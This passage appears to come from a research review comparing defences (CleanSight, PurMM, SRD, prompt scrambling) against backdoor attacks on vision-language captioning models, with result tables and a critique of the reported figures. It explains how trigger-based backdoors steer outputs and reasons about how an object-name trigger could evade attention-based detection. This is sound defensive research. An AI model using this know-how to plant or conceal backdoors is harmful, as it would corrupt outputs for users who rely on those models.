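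Suppose head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the one image token that contains the trigger and 0.06 to the other image tokens combined. CleanSight blocks the trigger token. If a later layer would have divided its attention the same way, blocking the token scales the remaining 0.70 up to 1, so the prompt's share rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and the other image tokens' share rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

The next table shows CleanSight's results on captioning, with CIDEr again measured on clean images.

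| Attack | COCO: success | COCO: CIDEr | Flickr8k: success | Flickr8k: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.2% → 0% | 135.7 → 133.3 | 99.6% → 1.6% | 133.2 → 131.2 |
| Blended | 99.6% → 0% | 125.4 → 124.0 | 98.1% → 2.3% | 133.6 → 131.1 |
| ISSBA | 98.1% → 0% | 125.1 → 124.6 | 92.1% → 0% | 131.5 → 126.9 |
| WaNet | 98.8% → 0.4% | 126.9 → 126.9 | 98.4% → 0% | 126.6 → 120.9 |
| TrojVLM | 100% → 0% | 126.0 → 123.7 | 94.9% → 4.7% | 104.0 → 95.5 |
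| VLOOD | 100% → 0.4% | 104.1 → 102.6 | 98.8% → 2.2% | 104.2 → 85.9 |

CleanSight stopped nearly all the attacks, including those whose triggers cover the whole image. It lowered the CIDEr score by less than 2% on COCO. On Flickr8k the score fell by 8% with TrojVLM and 18% with VLOOD, although Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as almost unchanged.

The VLOOD result suggests a high false-alarm rate. CleanSight leaves unflagged images alone, so it can lower the score on clean images only by flagging some of them. Even if every flagged image got a worthless caption, an 18% loss would require false alarms on roughly 18% of the images. If those captions kept half their usual score, the rate would be about twice as high. The reported false-alarm rates all come from question answering. They are much lower, at 2% to 5% in the standard tests and up to 8% in others, except when only about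 ten clean images were available for comparison, where the rate was just under 20%.

A false alarm from CleanSight makes the output worse but doesn't block it. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every image, flagged or not, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 10 to 14 points. They do not report CIDEr scores for triggered images after pruning, so we don't know how well CleanSight restores a true caption.

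It is also uncertain whether CleanSight works by removing the trigger. In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed a random 90% of image tokens instead of the ones CleanSight selects, and the attacks still succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. The BadNets patch probably covers four to nine of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, depending on how the image is resized. If so, random removal would eliminate all of them in 39% to 66% of cases, but the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Either other tokens must also carry information about the trigger, or the model must already have used that information in earlier layers.

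CleanSight's standard setting prunes any image token that receives more than 0.0001 of a head's attention. If a head spread just 6% of its attention evenly over the image, every token would exceed this limit, so CleanSight may remove much of the image as well as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this does little harm because the model has already absorbed the image's content in earlier layers. Removing that much may be unnecessary, since a limit ten times higher also stopped nearly all the attacks in question answering.

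Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the ratios or the distance normal, or to spread attention evenly over the image. In question answering, CleanSight still cut these attacks' success rate to 7.4% or less. It also worked when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

### PurMM: removing the most-watched parts of every image

Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, start from a similar observation. In the early layers of a backdoored model, attention looks much the same with and without a trigger, but in the later layers it concentrates on the trigger. PurMM locates the trigger in three stages:

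1. In every layer, it calculates the average attention that each image token receives, sorts the tokens into groups by this average, and marks the group with the highest attention as suspicious.
2. It keeps all the suspicious tokens from the later half of the layers. It keeps those from the earlier half only if they are next to one from the later half or are the same token.
3. It sets the remaining suspicious tokens to zero and runs the model again.

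The second stage protects ordinary parts of the image that attract attention only in the early layers. Without it, captions for triggered images were worse after the defence, with a CIDEr score of 47.5 instead of 65.4 on LLaVA.

The captioning tests used Flickr30k, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The trigger was a black square one sixteenth of the image's width, placed in the centre, and the target text was "I can't answer your question!". DiffPure, like SampDetox, adds noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

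| Defence | LLaVA: success | LLaVA: CIDEr, clean images | LLaVA: CIDEr, triggered images | InternVL2.5: success | InternVL2.5: CIDEr, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.2 | 11.2 | 85.5% | 47.8 |
| Remove random 20% of tokens | 77.8% | 68.8 | 14.3 | 74.1% | 47.1 |
| DiffPure | 36.8% | 44.7 | 27.9 | 22.4% | 35.1 |
| ZIP | 20.3% | 54.5 | 43.0 | 33.7% | 33.8 |
| PurMM | 5.4% | 66.2 | 65.4 | 27.3% | 46.2 |

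PurMM made captions for triggered images almost as good as those for clean ones on LLaVA, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded on InternVL2.5. DiffPure had a lower attack success rate on InternVL2.5, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' statement that PurMM had the lowest rate in every setting. However, DiffPure reduced caption quality much more.

PurMM removes the group of tokens with the highest attention from every image without first checking whether the image is suspicious, so a false-alarm rate would be meaningless. This removal probably explains why PurMM lowered the CIDEr score on clean images by 7% on LLaVA and 3% on InternVL2.5. Jiang and colleagues designed it for small triggers in one area and did not test it on triggers that cover the whole image. In question answering, it also worked against a trigger of three squares in random places, leaving an attack success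 rate of 3.6%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares PurMM and CleanSight. Both stopped BadNets completely, but TrojVLM still succeeded 50.0% of the time against PurMM and 11.7% against CleanSight. The researchers suggest that TrojVLM is harder to detect because it inserts its text into an otherwise normal caption. Three of them also worked on CleanSight, so the comparison isn't independent.

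In the same experiments, repairing the model's weights once took less computation than running PurMM on more than roughly 16 images or CleanSight on more than roughly 68. PurMM therefore adds about four times as much computation per image as CleanSight. A user who captions thousands of images would do better to repair the weights, if they have the original adaptor and permission to change the model.

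### Choosing masks by reinforcement learning

*SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed specifically for captioning. The defence hides parts of an image under red masks and uses reinforcement learning to decide where to put them. A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the eventual reward from each possible mask, and improves its estimates by trying masks and receiving rewards. The defender doesn't have to specify in advance what a trigger looks like.

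SRD applies masks to the images in the fine-tuning set, and the defender then retrains the captioner on them. SRD therefore can't help someone who has a finished model but no access to its training data. In principle, SRD's trained network could also mask incoming images, but a captioner that had never seen red masks in training might describe them.

### Scrambling the prompt

A user who can't read the attention weights could look for a trigger's effects in the output, but some older checks of this kind work poorly. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports a BadNets test on Flickr30k in which the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time without a defence, 88.5% with STRIP and 79.6% with an entropy-based filter. Tran and Nguyen's modified filters did better against fixed phrases.

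In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues change the prompt instead of the image. They replace every token of the user's question with a random one and run the model again. A clean model should give a different and less confident answer, while a backdoored model that has detected its trigger should repeat the attacker's text with the same confidence. Their detector flags an image if the two answers share a phrase and the model's confidence has hardly changed. The detector needs the model's word probabilities, which not every online service provides.

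In question answering, the detector reduced the success of BadNets and Blended attacks from at least 91% to at most 0.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean images. The researchers did not test it on captioning, where it may be less suitable because the prompt is usually the same for every image and contains no information about the picture. If a clean captioner still wrote "a brown dog on the grass" after receiving a scrambled prompt, the repeated phrase would make an ordinary photograph look suspicious, and only the confidence test could clear it.

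### Does a trigger always draw attention?

CleanSight and PurMM both assume that the trigger attracts unusual attention, as do two filters for training data, BYE by Rong and colleagues and TCAP by Liu and colleagues. The evidence for this assumption is strong when the target is a fixed phrase. Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the attention could turn the backdoor off, so attention was part of what made it work.

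*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from models that fill in the words of an answer gradually instead of writing from left to right. The researchers hid the image tokens that most influenced the output and found that the backdoors depended heavily on a few of them. With 45% of the tokens hidden, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their clean performance. One of the three backdoors caused misclassification, which resembles changing an object's name more than producing a fixed phrase does.

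The object-name attack of Fan and colleagues may not fit the assumption. Its faint mark is in the middle of the dog, and the 2024 attention maps showed the captioner's attention on the dog with or without the mark.

CleanSight could miss such a mark even if it drew a lot of attention. Suppose the image tokens that show the dog normally receive 0.20 of a head's attention. If the mark takes 0.15 of this and leaves 0.05 for the rest of the dog, the total for the image is still 0.20 and the ratio to the prompt doesn't change. CleanSight would flag the image only if the mark also drew attention away from the prompt.

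PurMM works on individual tokens, so it is more likely to find the mark. But if the mark and the dog were in the same high-attention group, PurMM would remove both, and the caption might not mention any animal. If it removed only the mark, the remaining tokens might be enough to restore the word "dog", unless the image encoder had already spread the mark's effect to them.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested the object-name attack. The results on TrojVLM suggest that it would be difficult to defend against. TrojVLM leaves most of the caption intact, and it was the hardest attack for both defences in the direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TrojVLM shifts attention only slightly because the captioner still has to describe the picture. The object-name attack changes only one noun, so it leaves even more of the caption intact.

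A test would need a newer captioner, because CleanSight's ratio can't be calculated for the LSTM captioners that Fan and colleagues attacked, which have no text prompt. One suitable attack is BadToken, which makes LLaVA call dogs cats when a logo appears in the corner of the image. Because the logo is separate from the animal, extra attention to it should be easier to see than extra attention to a mark on the dog. Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM on a logo trigger, and the attack's success fell to 5.8%, but that attack's target was a fixed refusal to answer a question. TokenSwap, which exchanges the subject and object of a sentence, would also be suitable. Zhifang Zhang led the work on both this attack and CleanSight, but the CleanSight experiments don't include TokenSwap.
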